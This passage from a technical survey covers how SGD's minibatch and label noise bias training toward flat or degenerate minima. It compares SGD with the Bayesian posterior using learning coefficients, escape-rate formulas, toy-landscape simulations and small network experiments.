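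Ordinary minibatch noise, without random labels, follows a similar rule. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive

$$C(w)\approx\frac{2L(w)}{B}\,H(w^*)$$

for squared loss near a minimum. The gradient on each example is proportional to its error, so the noise covariance is roughly an average of squared errors times $\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\mathsf T}$. Replacing each squared error with the average squared error, which is the loss itself, gives the formula. By this rule the noise fades in flat directions and also fades everywhere as the loss falls. At zero loss it vanishes, which is why much of the theory adds label noise.

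### When the proportionality fails

Replacing each squared error with the average works only if errors and gradients are unrelated. Suppose a model outputs $w_1$ for two examples with correct answers 1 and −1, and $w_2$ for two examples with correct answer 0. The loss is $(w_1^2+w_2^2+1)/2$, so the curvature at the minimum is 1 in both directions. With a batch of one, the formula gives a noise variance of 1 in each direction. The true variance is 2 along $w_1$ and 0 along $w_2$, because only the first two examples have nonzero error there. Mori and colleagues argue that gradients in large networks behave enough like random vectors to avoid this problem, and they checked the approximation experimentally during training.

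They also drop the Hessian term that contains the errors, citing evidence that it doesn't affect the large eigenvalues. It can still affect the small ones, so the formula has the least support in nearly flat directions, the directions that distinguish a low learning coefficient from a high one.

Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, model each batch's loss as the full loss shifted sideways by a small random amount. The batch gradient then differs from the full gradient by the Hessian $H$ times the shift, so the noise covariance is proportional to $H^2$ rather than $H$. A direction with a tenth of the curvature gets a hundredth of the noise variance. They argue that their main conclusions require only that the noise be stronger in directions of higher curvature.

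### Drift along a smooth valley

Noise with covariance proportional to $H$ has no component along the floor of a valley. SGD can still drift along the floor, as the particle does in Larsson's example, because the noise pushes the weights up the sides, where the gradient points partly towards the wider part of the valley.

Blanc and colleagues proved in 2020 that label noise makes SGD lower the trace of the Hessian in this way. Their proof covers about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps, during which the trace falls by about $\eta^{0.4}$. Ignoring constants, a learning rate of 0.01 gives about 1,600 steps and a fall of about 0.16. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, by Damian and colleagues, joins many such stretches together to prove that SGD comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus a flatness penalty. It also covers other losses, including the logistic loss, as long as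 the noise covariance is a constant multiple of the Hessian.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe the whole path over a number of steps proportional to $\eta^{-2}$, in the limit of small learning rates. If $C=cH$, the weights follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\frac c4\,P\,\nabla\operatorname{tr}H(w)$$

where one unit of time is $1/\eta^2$ steps and $P$ keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the set of minima. The motion has no random part in the limit. For noise of equal strength in every direction, their theorem gives a random walk along the set, with a drift that lowers the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues.

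The theorem assumes that the minima form a smooth surface and that the loss has positive curvature in every direction leading off it. This excludes points where surfaces of minima cross and valleys whose sides rise like $w^4$. The theorem therefore shows a preference for low curvature only among solutions with equal learning coefficients.

Yang, Tang and Tu found the same kind of preference with a simpler noise model. Their valley has loss $\tfrac12k(x)y^2$, and the noise has fixed strength across the valley and is $\kappa$ times weaker along it. The long-run probability density of SGD's position $x$ along the valley is proportional to $k(x)^{-\kappa/2}$. Halving the curvature therefore raises the density by a factor of about 1.4 when the noise is equal in both directions ($\kappa=1$), and by a factor of 32 when $\kappa=10$. If the valley floor slopes gently towards a sharper solution, SGD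 settles at a flatter one only when the noise exceeds a threshold. Their $k(x)$ is positive everywhere, so $\lambda$ doesn't vary along the level valley.

Li and colleagues also prove that the drift can improve generalisation. They train a linear model whose coefficients have the form $u_j^2-v_j^2$, on data where only $q$ of the $d$ true coefficients are nonzero. SGD with label noise recovers the true coefficients from a number of examples proportional to $q\ln d$, while gradient descent started from large weights needs a number proportional to $d$. Ignoring constants, this is about 92 examples compared with 10,000 when $q=10$ and $d=10{,}000$.

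In this model, the drift shrinks a weighted sum of the squared weights and pushes the unnecessary weights to zero. The end point lies on the edge of the smooth surface, where the theorem's assumptions no longer hold, so Li and colleagues needed a separate argument to show that the path converges there. Along the path, the Hessian has as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are examples, but at the end point it has at most $q$. The drift therefore makes the Hessian more degenerate in this model. $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily fall too, because a Hessian can lose rank without a change in $\lambda$, as it does where the two lines of $w_1^2w_2^2$ cross.

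### The quartic valley with label noise

Larsson's example $L=w_1^4w_2^2$ is the squared loss of a model with output $f=w_1^2w_2$ and correct output 0. As before, $\lambda$ is 1/2 on the line $w_2=0$ away from the origin and 1/4 on the line $w_1=0$. Let $\bar\xi$ be the average label noise in a batch, which has variance $s^2/B$. One step of SGD is

$$w_1\leftarrow w_1-4\eta\,w_1w_2\,(w_1^2w_2-\bar\xi),\qquad w_2\leftarrow w_2-2\eta\,w_1^2\,(w_1^2w_2-\bar\xi)$$

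Start on the first line and hold $w_1$ fixed. Each step multiplies $w_2$ by $1-2\eta w_1^4$ and adds $2\eta w_1^2\bar\xi$. The variance of $w_2$ stops changing when

$$\langle w_2^2\rangle=\frac{\eta s^2}{B\,(1-\eta w_1^4)}\approx\frac{\eta s^2}{B}$$

The slope that pulls $w_2$ back and the noise variance that spreads it out both fade like $w_1^4$, so the spread of $w_2$ is nearly the same all along the valley. In the step for $w_1$, the new noise $\bar\xi$ is independent of $w_2$ and averages to zero. The average change is therefore

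$$-4\eta\,w_1^3\,\langle w_2^2\rangle\approx-\frac{4\eta^2s^2}{B}\,w_1^3$$

The formula of Li and colleagues gives the same result, with $\operatorname{tr}H=2w_1^4$ and $c=2s^2/B$.

Like Larsson's drift of $-2/w_1$, the label-noise drift points towards the line with the lower $\lambda$. But it shrinks to zero as $w_1$ does, while Larsson's grows without limit. This is because label noise makes the drift follow the slope of the curvature, which is zero at $w_1=0$, whereas noise of equal strength makes it follow the slope of the curvature's logarithm, which becomes infinite there. The table compares the two drifts for $\eta=0.01$ and $s=B=1$, with the variance of the equal-strength noise set to 4 so that the drifts match at $w_1=1$.

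| $w_1$ | Variance of label noise across the valley | Drift per step, label noise | Drift per step, equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.0004 | −0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.00005 | −0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0.0064 | −0.0000032 | −0.002 |

The last column uses Larsson's limiting formula, which is only rough below about $w_1=0.5$ at this noise level. By that formula, a particle starting at $w_1=1$ reaches the other line after 2,500 steps on average. With label noise, $1/w_1^2$ grows by $8\eta^2s^2/B$ per step, so going from 1 to 0.5 takes 3,750 steps and going from 1 to 0.3 takes about 12,600. This rate gives about 124,000 steps to reach 0.1, but that figure is an extrapolation, because near $w_1=\sqrt{2\eta s^2/B}$, which is 0.14 here, $w_2$ no longer settles faster than $w_1$ moves and the averaging is no longer valid.

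The two kinds of noise also differ on the second line, $w_1=0$. The gradient of $f$ is zero there, so every SGD step is zero, whereas a Langevin particle keeps moving along the line.

In this example, label noise does little to bring the weights to the degenerate line along the other valley, but it can keep them there once they are close. Near $w_2=1$ with $w_1$ very small, each step multiplies $w_1$ by about $1+4\eta\bar\xi$. If the label noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, this factor is either 1.04 or 0.96. One step of each kind multiplies $w_1$ by 0.9984, so in a typical run $w_1$ halves about every 870 steps.

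### Escape from one valley to another

SGD has to climb over a barrier to reach a separate set of solutions, and noise that increases with curvature makes a sharp valley easier to leave. Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, derive a long-run distribution in which an "effective potential" replaces the loss. In one dimension, if the noise variance is constant throughout a valley, this potential is the loss divided by that variance. If the variance is also proportional to the valley's curvature, the same rise in loss adds a tenth as much to the potential in a valley with ten times the curvature.

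Their derivation assumes isolated minima, an invertible noise covariance, and a condition ensuring that the effective potential exists. The first two assumptions fail for a network with more weights than examples. For that case, Bradley and colleagues add Gaussian noise to SGD and a penalty on large weights. The extra noise makes the algorithm more like Langevin dynamics, so the result no longer describes minibatch noise alone. A 2020 theory by Xie and colleagues also explains the preference for flat minima, treating SGD as a continuous random motion. Li and colleagues call its derivation heuristic.

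Mori and colleagues' escape rate depends on the number of steep directions as well as on how steep they are. In their formula the noise is proportional to the loss. Measuring time in units that stretch and shrink with the loss turns the motion into Langevin-like motion on the landscape $\log L$, with noise that no longer varies from place to place. Escape then depends on the ratio between the loss $L_s$ at the pass and the loss $L_*$ at the minimum:

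$$\text{escape rate}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{L_s}{L_*}\right)^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta a}+1-\frac r2\right)}$$

Here $a$ is the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape, and $r$ is the number of stiff directions (those whose curvature is not close to zero). The table shows this factor for $B=10$, $\eta=0.1$ and a pass whose loss is ten times that of the minimum.

| Curvature $a$ | Stiff directions $r$ | Factor in the escape rate |
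|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 10 | 16 | $10^{-3}$ |
| 5 | 10 | $10^{-16}$ |

Halving the curvature or removing stiff directions makes escape from a minimum far slower. Each stiff direction adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient $\lambda$, so the slower escape from minima with fewer stiff directions is closer to a preference for low $\lambda$ than anything in the theory of smooth valleys.

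But the theory leaves out any contribution from the remaining directions. Mori and colleagues assume that the curvature in those directions is vanishingly small, that SGD doesn't move along them, and that the stiff directions stay the same throughout the valley. A direction where the loss rises like $w^4$ is therefore treated the same as one where the loss is constant, although the first adds 1/4 to $\lambda$ and the second adds nothing. The formula also requires positive curvature along the escape route, so it doesn't apply at a point like the origin for the loss $w_1^4w_2^2$, where every curvature is zero.

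Escape theory also commonly assumes that the weights settle into a steady distribution within the valley before leaving it, and that they leave by one most likely path. The derivation holds in the limit of weak noise, where $\eta/B$ goes to zero. Mori and colleagues conclude that a minimum becomes unstable when $r$ exceeds $2(B/(\eta a)+1)$, which is 22 in the first two rows of the table. In that limit the threshold goes to infinity, so their conclusion applies the formula outside the conditions under which they derived it. If the loss at the minimum is zero, ordinary minibatch noise vanishes there and SGD can't escape.

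### Hops that freeze

In *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that SGD settles on a valley early in training. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, always from the same starting weights but with different batches, batch sizes and learning rates. The runs ended in several separate valleys. The loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions' weights tended to be higher when the solutions misclassified different test images.

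To find out which valley a run was in at different points in training, they copied it at each point and continued the copies with full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise. Early copies ended in sharp valleys with a high test loss, and later copies ended in flatter valleys with a lower one. Almost all copies taken after the training loss fell below 0.1 ended in solutions that misclassified the same images, so the run had effectively stopped hopping between valleys. Smaller batches delayed this point and led to flatter final solutions. The copies differed only in how long the noisy phase had lasted, so this experiment is better evidence for an effect of noise than a comparison of finished runs.

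Their explanation is a landscape with one valley that forks as training proceeds. In their two-valley model, the loss near one branch is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0(y)+\frac{x\,(x-g(y))}{f(y)}$$

where $y$ measures progress and $x$ runs across the fork. The floor of this branch is at $x=g/2$, its curvature across the fork is $2/f$, and the ridge at $x=0$ is $g^2/(4f)$ higher. Early on, the noise can carry the weights across the ridge. As the branches separate, the barrier grows until hops become too rare to matter. Mori and colleagues' formula suggests another reason for the freezing, since the noise weakens as the loss falls.

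The model has positive curvature across both branches, so it represents a choice between a flatter valley and a sharper one, with no difference in $\lambda$ in that direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues define flatness by the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues, so their measurements can't detect such a difference either. Timing is another problem for explanations based on $\lambda$. If SGD commits to a valley at a loss of around 0.1, the valleys should be compared at that tolerance, but the learning coefficient describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero.

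### Why SGD balances rescaled layers

Dinh and colleagues' objection to curvature left open whether SGD favours some rescaled versions of a solution over others. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that it does. Let $u$ and $w$ be two sets of weights that can be rescaled against each other without changing the loss on any example. Treating SGD as a continuous random motion, they find

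$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(\|u\|^2-\|w\|^2\bigr)=-\frac{\eta}{B}\bigl(u^{\mathsf T}C_1u-w^{\mathsf T}C_2w\bigr)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ describe how much the gradients vary between examples. The equation has no random term, because no example's gradient has a component along the direction of rescaling. The change stops when the two layers have equal total gradient noise. With no noise, $\|u\|^2-\|w\|^2$ would keep its starting value. With noise of equal strength in every direction, it would spread out without limit in their example.

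In the two-weight example $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, label noise makes the difference $w_1^2-w_2^2$ shrink exponentially. With noise of variance 1, a batch size of one and $\eta=0.01$, the difference shrinks by about 0.04% per step. A run that starts at (2, 0.5) reduces it by 99% in about 11,500 steps and ends near (1, 1). SGD therefore favors some solutions over others that have the same learning coefficient.

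If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, the rescaled version with balanced noise also has the lowest Hessian trace. Rescaling keeps the product of the two layers' contributions to the trace fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. SGD therefore doesn't settle at the badly rescaled networks in Dinh and colleagues' proof if training lasts long enough and the noise doesn't vanish first. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, with noisy labels, every active neuron in a two-layer ReLU network has enough gradient noise for the law to affect it. In a test with 200 hidden neurons, the noise in the two layers balanced exactly and the sizes of the weights approximately.

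They also find an exact long-run distribution for a small model. It predicts $vx$ from an input $x$, where $v=uw$ is the product of two weights. When $x$ and the correct answer $y$ tend to have the same sign, the distribution of $v$ is

$$p(v)\propto\frac{1}{v^{3/2}\,q(v)}\exp\left(-\frac1T\int\frac{\beta_1v-\beta_2}{2v\,q(v)}\,dv\right),\qquad v>0$$

Here $T=\eta/B$, $\beta_1$ is the average of $x^2$, $\beta_2$ is the average of $xy$, and $q(v)$ is the variance of $x(vx-y)$ across examples. For the two-weight example with label noise, $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$ and $q=s^2$, which gives

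$$p(v)\propto v^{\frac{1}{2Ts^2}-\frac32}\,e^{-\frac{v}{2Ts^2}}$$

This is a gamma distribution with mean $1-Ts^2$. With $T=0.01$ and $s=1$, the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so SGD stays near the correct value of 1 with a slight bias towards zero.

When $Ts^2$ reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a valid distribution, and the only long-run state is $u=w=0$. With $s=5$ and a batch of one, this happens at a learning rate of 0.04. At $u=w=0$, both weights have zero gradient on every example, so SGD can't leave, even though the model outputs 0 where the answer is 1. Strong noise can therefore draw SGD to a point where the noise vanishes, even if that point fits the data badly.

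The posterior for this model has positive density everywhere in the plane of weights, but SGD's long-run distribution lies entirely on the lines where $|u|=|w|$, which have no area. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is therefore infinite in both directions. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD approximates the posterior poorly when the model has such symmetries.

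However, an infinite divergence is a poor measure of how far apart the predictions are. Any distribution confined to a line has infinite divergence from one spread over the plane, and adding even tiny Gaussian noise to both weights would make SGD's divergence from the posterior finite. The confinement is also exact only in the limit of infinite training time. The result rules out treating SGD's weights as posterior samples in this model, but the distribution of $v$, which determines the predictions, could still resemble the posterior's.

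### How far the results extend

These proofs mostly take the learning rate to zero or treat training as continuous. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, work with single steps of finite size. They pair the model's output $f$ with a second function $\chi$ of the weights, whose gradient is perpendicular to that of $f$ everywhere. Continuous training without noise would leave $\chi$ unchanged. A step $-\eta g\nabla f$, where $g$ is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the output, changes it by

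$$\Delta\chi=\frac{\eta^2g^2}{2}\,\nabla f^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla^2\chi\,\nabla f+O(\eta^3)$$

For $f=w_1w_2$, $\chi$ is $(w_1^2-w_2^2)/2$, and each step multiplies it by $1-\eta^2g^2$. SGD therefore balances the weights even when treated as discrete steps, but only while $g$ keeps varying. The balancing stops if the model fits every example and the labels carry no noise.

The same method gives an exact result for the quartic valley. With $f=w_1^2w_2$, the function $\chi=w_1^2/2-w_2^2$ has a gradient perpendicular to that of $f$, and each step multiplies $\chi$ by exactly $1-2\eta^2g^2w_1^2$. If the steps are small enough to keep this factor positive, $\chi$ can't change sign. A run from (1, 0) starts with $\chi=1/2$, so $w_1^2$ stays above $2w_2^2$. The run could meet the line $w_1=0$ only at the origin, so it can't move along that line as a Langevin particle does.

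Aladrah and colleagues use the mechanism to design a model biased towards the output values −1 and 1. They choose a formula for the output whose derivatives with respect to the weights all vanish at certain points, where the output is −1 or 1. Under stated conditions, the noise multiplies one weight by random factors that shrink it towards zero, much as it shrinks $w_1$ near the degenerate line. Degeneracy can thus attract SGD, but here the researchers determined which functions it favours by choosing how weights map to outputs. They also assume that every example pushes the weights along the same gradient $\nabla f$. For models other than the simple product, they must prove convergence of $\chi$ case by case.

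Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, follow the average and the spread of the weights over many runs. Up to small corrections for the step size, the average moves downhill on

$$L_{\text{eff}}=L+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(SH)$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the weights across runs. In the quartic valley, $S$ has one important entry, the variance $\eta s^2/B$ of $w_2$. The extra term is then $\eta s^2w_1^4/B$, and one step down its slope changes $w_1$ by $-4\eta^2s^2w_1^3/B$, the same as before. This theory doesn't require a smooth set of minima, so it applies to more landscapes than Li and colleagues' theorem.

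It also includes the overshooting that keeps gradient descent out of sharp minima, which the usual continuous-time equations leave out. When the curvature reaches $2/\eta$, the spread of the weights grows without limit. In the quartic valley with $\eta=0.01$, this happens at $w_1\approx3.2$, where the exact variance of $w_2$ given earlier becomes infinite. Schmid and Murray find that differences in curvature between batches lower this threshold below $2/\eta$.

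They assume that the weights have a nearly Gaussian distribution across runs and that the spread is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. In tests on a deep linear network and on a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, the theory failed when the distribution became strongly non-Gaussian. In the quartic valley, the typical size of $w_2$ is 0.1 at the settings used here, which is small compared with $w_1=1$ but not with $w_1=0.14$. The approximation therefore does not cover the last part of the approach to the degenerate line, and the assumptions of Li and colleagues' theorem exclude the crossing itself.

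## Simulations on small landscapes and toy networks

The approximations for minibatch noise break down close to a fully degenerate minimum, but we can still run SGD there. In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Macé did this on four landscapes with one or two weights. With so few weights, we can also calculate the learning coefficients and the posterior by hand and compare them with where SGD went.

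### Four landscapes

Each landscape comes from a model that multiplies its input by a polynomial $Q(w)$ of the weights. The inputs are random and the labels are pure noise with variance 1, so the best output is always zero. The average loss is $Q(w)^2/2$ plus a constant, so the minima are where $Q=0$. At a minimum, the label noise still adds noise to the training gradient unless the gradient of $Q$ is zero there, in which case every curvature of the loss is also zero.

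The third column of the table gives how fast the posterior shifts toward the more degenerate minimum as the number of examples $n$ grows.

| $Q^2$ | $\lambda$ at the competing minima | Growth of the posterior's preference | Result with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$ | 1/2 at $-w_0$, 1/4 at $w_0$ | $n^{1/4}$ | Almost all runs moved to $w_0$ |
| $(w+w_0)^4(w-w_0)^6$ | 1/4 at $-w_0$, 1/6 at $w_0$ | $n^{1/12}$ | Runs stayed in the valley where they started |
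| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^2$ | 1/2 on the line $w_1=0$, 1/3 at the origin | $n^{1/6}$ | Runs drifted slowly towards the origin |
| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^4$ | 1/4 on the line $w_1=0$, 1/4 at the origin with $m=2$ | $\log n$ | Runs stopped at the line |

### Escape from a sharp minimum

The landscape $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$ has a sharp, quadratic minimum at $-w_0$ and a degenerate one at $w_0$. Corlouer and Macé started 10,000 runs at random points between the two, with $w_0=1.8$, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. Within 500 steps, almost all the runs in the sharp valley had crossed into the degenerate one, and the fraction remaining fell exponentially. With a flat prior and 10,000 examples (500 batches of 20), the posterior also has more mass in the degenerate valley, about 59 times as much as in the sharp one.

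But the step size may explain this escape better than degeneracy does. The curvature at the sharp minimum is $3.6^4$, or about 168, so the learning rate times the curvature is 1.68, close to 2, the stability limit for gradient descent without noise. The post's gradient formula gives twice the gradient of the stated loss. If the runs used that formula, the product was 3.36 and the sharp minimum was unstable even without noise.

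Tests with other settings fit this explanation. Runs escaped when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and $w_0$ was above about 1.6, while batch size had only a small effect. Moving the minima apart made escape easier, even though it raises the barrier between them, because it also sharpens the minimum at $-w_0$. Corlouer and Macé suggest that a rare batch moves the weights far up the side of the valley, where the gradient is large enough for the next step to carry them across the barrier.

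### No escape between two degenerate minima

When both minima are degenerate, as in $(w+w_0)^4(w-w_0)^6$, the curvature and the noise vanish at both. No run that started in the valley around $-w_0$ reached $w_0$, although $w_0$ has the lower learning coefficient. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, made no difference.

More runs ended at $w_0$ than at $-w_0$, but only because more of them started in its valley. If the starting points are spread evenly between the two minima, small downhill steps take 60% of them to $w_0$. With $w_0=1$ and a flat prior, the posterior puts about 78% of its mass around $w_0$ for 5,000 examples and about 86% for five million. As Corlouer and Macé point out, this share approaches 100% with more data. But it grows so slowly that the posterior can look fairly similar to the distribution of SGD's endpoints for realistic amounts of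 data. The similarity would be a coincidence, since SGD's share depends on the starting points and the posterior's depends on the volume near each minimum.

### A valley with a stiff direction, and one without

The other two landscapes have no barrier. In $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^2$, every point on the line $w_1=0$ has the lowest loss, and the origin is the most degenerate of these points. Away from the origin, the loss has positive curvature across the line, so minibatch noise can make the weights drift along the line, as in the quartic valley. Corlouer and Macé found that the weights in 1,000 runs zigzagged along the line towards the origin but had not reached it after 5,000 steps. They conjecture that SGD and the posterior both concentrate at the origin in the limit.

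SGD approaches that limit slowly. The same averaging argument gives an average change in $w_2$ of $-\eta^2w_2^3/B$ per step here. At a learning rate of 0.01 with batches of 20, plain SGD would need about 300,000 steps to go from $w_2=1$ to $w_2=0.5$. The posterior shifts toward $w_2=0$ with far less data. With 5,000 examples and a flat prior, its density is about 14 times as high at $w_2=0$ as at $w_2=1$.

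Changing the last factor from $w_1^2$ to $w_1^4$ removes the curvature across the line. The gradient of $Q$ is then zero everywhere on the line, so every minibatch gradient is zero there too. Runs that came close to the line stopped, and their distance from the origin stayed constant. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) calls sets of weight settings that SGD can't leave "invariant sets", and argues that gradient noise can attract SGD to them.

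The trap depends on the kind of noise as well as the shape of the landscape. Noise of equal strength in every direction would keep pushing the weights off the line. The valley widens like $1/w_2$ towards the origin, so a Langevin particle would have a drift of $-1/w_2$, as in Larsson's analysis of $w_1^2w_2^2$.

The post describes this as a case where SGD fails to reach the most degenerate point. One passage gives the origin a higher $\lambda$ than the line, although the post defines more degenerate points as having lower $\lambda$. The origin and the line actually have the same $\lambda$, and only the multiplicity is higher at the origin, so the posterior favors the origin only weakly. Its density is about 2.8 times as high at $w_2=0$ as at $w_2=1$ with 5,000 examples, and about 6.6 times as high with five million.

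$\lambda$ does differ in a slightly modified example, $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^4w_1^4$, where it is $1/6$ at the origin and $1/4$ on the rest of the line. The gradient of $Q$ is still zero along the whole line, so SGD still could not move along it. SGD can therefore stop at a solution with a higher learning coefficient than a neighbouring solution, even when no barrier separates them.

### Polygons in a toy network

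Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared SGD with the posterior on an actual neural network, though one small enough to have an exact formula for its average loss. It takes six inputs, compresses them into two dimensions and tries to reproduce them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx+b)$$

The matrix $W$ gives each input an arrow in the plane, and $b$ adds a bias to each output, for 18 weights in total. "Superposition" means storing more features than there are dimensions. It works here because only one input is nonzero at a time, with a random size between 0 and 1, so negative biases can suppress most of the interference between arrows.

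Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient of the average loss is zero when the arrows form certain regular polygons. In the 6-gon, the six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon, and the network ignores the sixth input.

Each learning coefficient here is half the number of directions that affect the loss. Rotating all the arrows of the 6-gon together leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions affect it, and $\lambda=17/2=8.5$. In the 5-gon, the ignored input's arrow and bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives $\lambda=14/2=7$.

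The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and the 6-gon a loss of 0.04819. The comparison below uses the leading terms of the free energy, $nL+\lambda\log n$.

| Examples | Free energy of the 5-gon | Free energy of the 6-gon | Region with more posterior mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.8 | 54.7 | 5-gon, by a factor of about 46 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 | 6-gon, by a factor of about 27,000 |

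With little data, the 5-gon's extra freedom outweighs its higher loss. Each example adds 0.02055 to the 6-gon's advantage in fit, while its disadvantage in complexity grows only as $1.5\log n$, so the 6-gon eventually holds more mass. Chen and colleagues also included the prior density at each solution. This moves the predicted switch from 445 to 601 examples, because the prior density is higher for small weights and the 6-gon's weights are larger.

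They tested the prediction by sampling the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. For each number of examples, they drew ten datasets and classified the sampled weights by the number of corners in the polygon. The switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon appeared between 600 and 700 examples.

This close match depends on the scale of the loss. The paper's probability model uses half the squared error, but its table of losses uses the full squared error. A variant of the 5-gon that always outputs the ignored input's average value, 1/12, confirms this. The change should lower the squared error by $(1/12)^2$, or 0.00694, and the loss in the table falls by exactly that amount, from 0.06874 to 0.06180. Halving the losses to fit the probability model moves the switch to about 1,010 examples using only the leading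 terms, and to about 1,317 when the prior is included. If the sampler used the stated model, the formula was wrong by a factor of about two. Constants missing from the calculation, such as the effect of curvature, could account for this error. The sampling still confirms that the switch happens in the predicted direction.

### SGD on the same network

To compare this with SGD, Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples in batches of 20, at a learning rate of 0.005, for 4,500 passes through the data. They started the runs near a 4-gon, which ignores two inputs, so that training would pass through solutions with high loss. Most of the 30 random seeds gave no transition. In the rest, the loss stayed level near one polygon, then dropped quickly as the arrows rearranged into another.

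A second experiment started 400 runs from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. Their losses also levelled off at the losses of known polygons, and polygons with lower loss had higher estimates of $\lambda$. The estimates were rough, and some for the most degenerate polygons were negative, which is impossible for a learning coefficient. Chen and colleagues still consider the ranking correct.

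During training, SGD therefore moved from solutions with high loss and low $\lambda$ to solutions with low loss and high $\lambda$, just as the posterior does as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues propose the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that every transition in training has a corresponding transition in the posterior. Their calculations support this for most of the transitions they saw but are inconclusive for two.

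The hypothesis is less demanding than it sounds. On the leading terms, two solutions swap places in the posterior when

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\lambda_{\text{new}}-\lambda_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{old}}-L_{\text{new}}}$$

Training lowers the loss, so the denominator is positive. If $\lambda$ rises, the right-hand side is positive, and some $n$ solves the equation unless the ratio is very small. So a matching Bayesian transition almost always exists when the loss falls and $\lambda$ rises.

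The two processes also follow this order for different reasons. The posterior changes because more examples give the loss more weight relative to $\lambda\log n$. During an SGD run, the dataset stays the same, so the posterior doesn't change. The loss falls because each step goes roughly downhill. In this network, a lower loss usually requires representing more inputs, which fixes more of the weights and raises $\lambda$. Any method that lowers the loss in stages could show the same pattern, whether or not it favors low $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues' experiments did not include noise-free training, so they can't separate the effects of the noise and the gradient.

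SGD and the posterior also differ in where they end up. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest transition in the posterior. Some runs went instead to the variant that outputs 1/12 for the ignored input, which has the same $\lambda$ as the 6-gon (8.5) but a higher loss. With 1,000 examples, the leading terms of the free energy favour the 6-gon over this variant by a factor of about 900, even with the halved losses. Chen and colleagues suggest that a barrier or a long distance can keep SGD from making a transition that the posterior makes.

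### Deep linear networks: the order without the noise

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no ReLUs between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss landscape still has saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can fall in some direction. Suppose the target is also a matrix. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along certain perpendicular directions. If training starts from small weights, the network learns the largest singular value first, then the next largest, and so on. Between these stages, training slows down near a saddle point.

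For two layers and no noise, the strength $w$ that the network has learned along a direction with singular value $s$ follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=2(s-w)\,w$$

Growth is slow at first because $w$ is small, then speeds up, and stops at $w=s$. Starting from $w=0.01$, a direction with $s=1$ reaches half its final strength after 2.3 units of time, and one with $s=0.5$ after 3.9. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on such networks as an example of training moving from simpler to more complex solutions. The equation has no noise term, so complexity can increase in stages without noise.

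Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, examined what minibatch noise adds. They modelled SGD as a continuous random motion whose noise depends on the weights. For a network with $D$ layers and noise-free labels, the variance of the noise in $w$ is proportional to

$$(s-w)^2\,w^{4(D-1)/D}$$

The noise is zero before learning starts and again when it is complete. With four layers the exponent is 3, so the noise is strongest when $w$ has reached 60% of its final value. A peak in the noise therefore indicates that a direction is close to being learned, but it doesn't cause SGD to learn that direction rather than another.

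In a six-layer network with five singular values to learn, SGD learned them in the same order as gradient descent but took longer. Without label noise, both methods ended at the same values. Label noise with a variance of 0.1 spread SGD's final values around the target but did not change the order in which they were learned.

The continuous model predicted the speed of learning less reliably. In one comparison, real SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the directions, while the simulated continuous motion took 30. The experiments also didn't fully satisfy the theory's assumptions that neighbouring layers stay balanced and that the network's directions stay aligned with the target's.

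Noise can matter more in other linear networks. Corlouer and colleagues cite Pesme and colleagues (2021), who found that noise leads to sparser solutions in networks with diagonal matrices, and Wang and Jacot (2023), who studied training with a penalty on large weights. With that penalty, SGD's noise can move the weights to a matrix of lower rank but not back, whereas Langevin noise can move them in both directions.

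### Different ways to compute the identity

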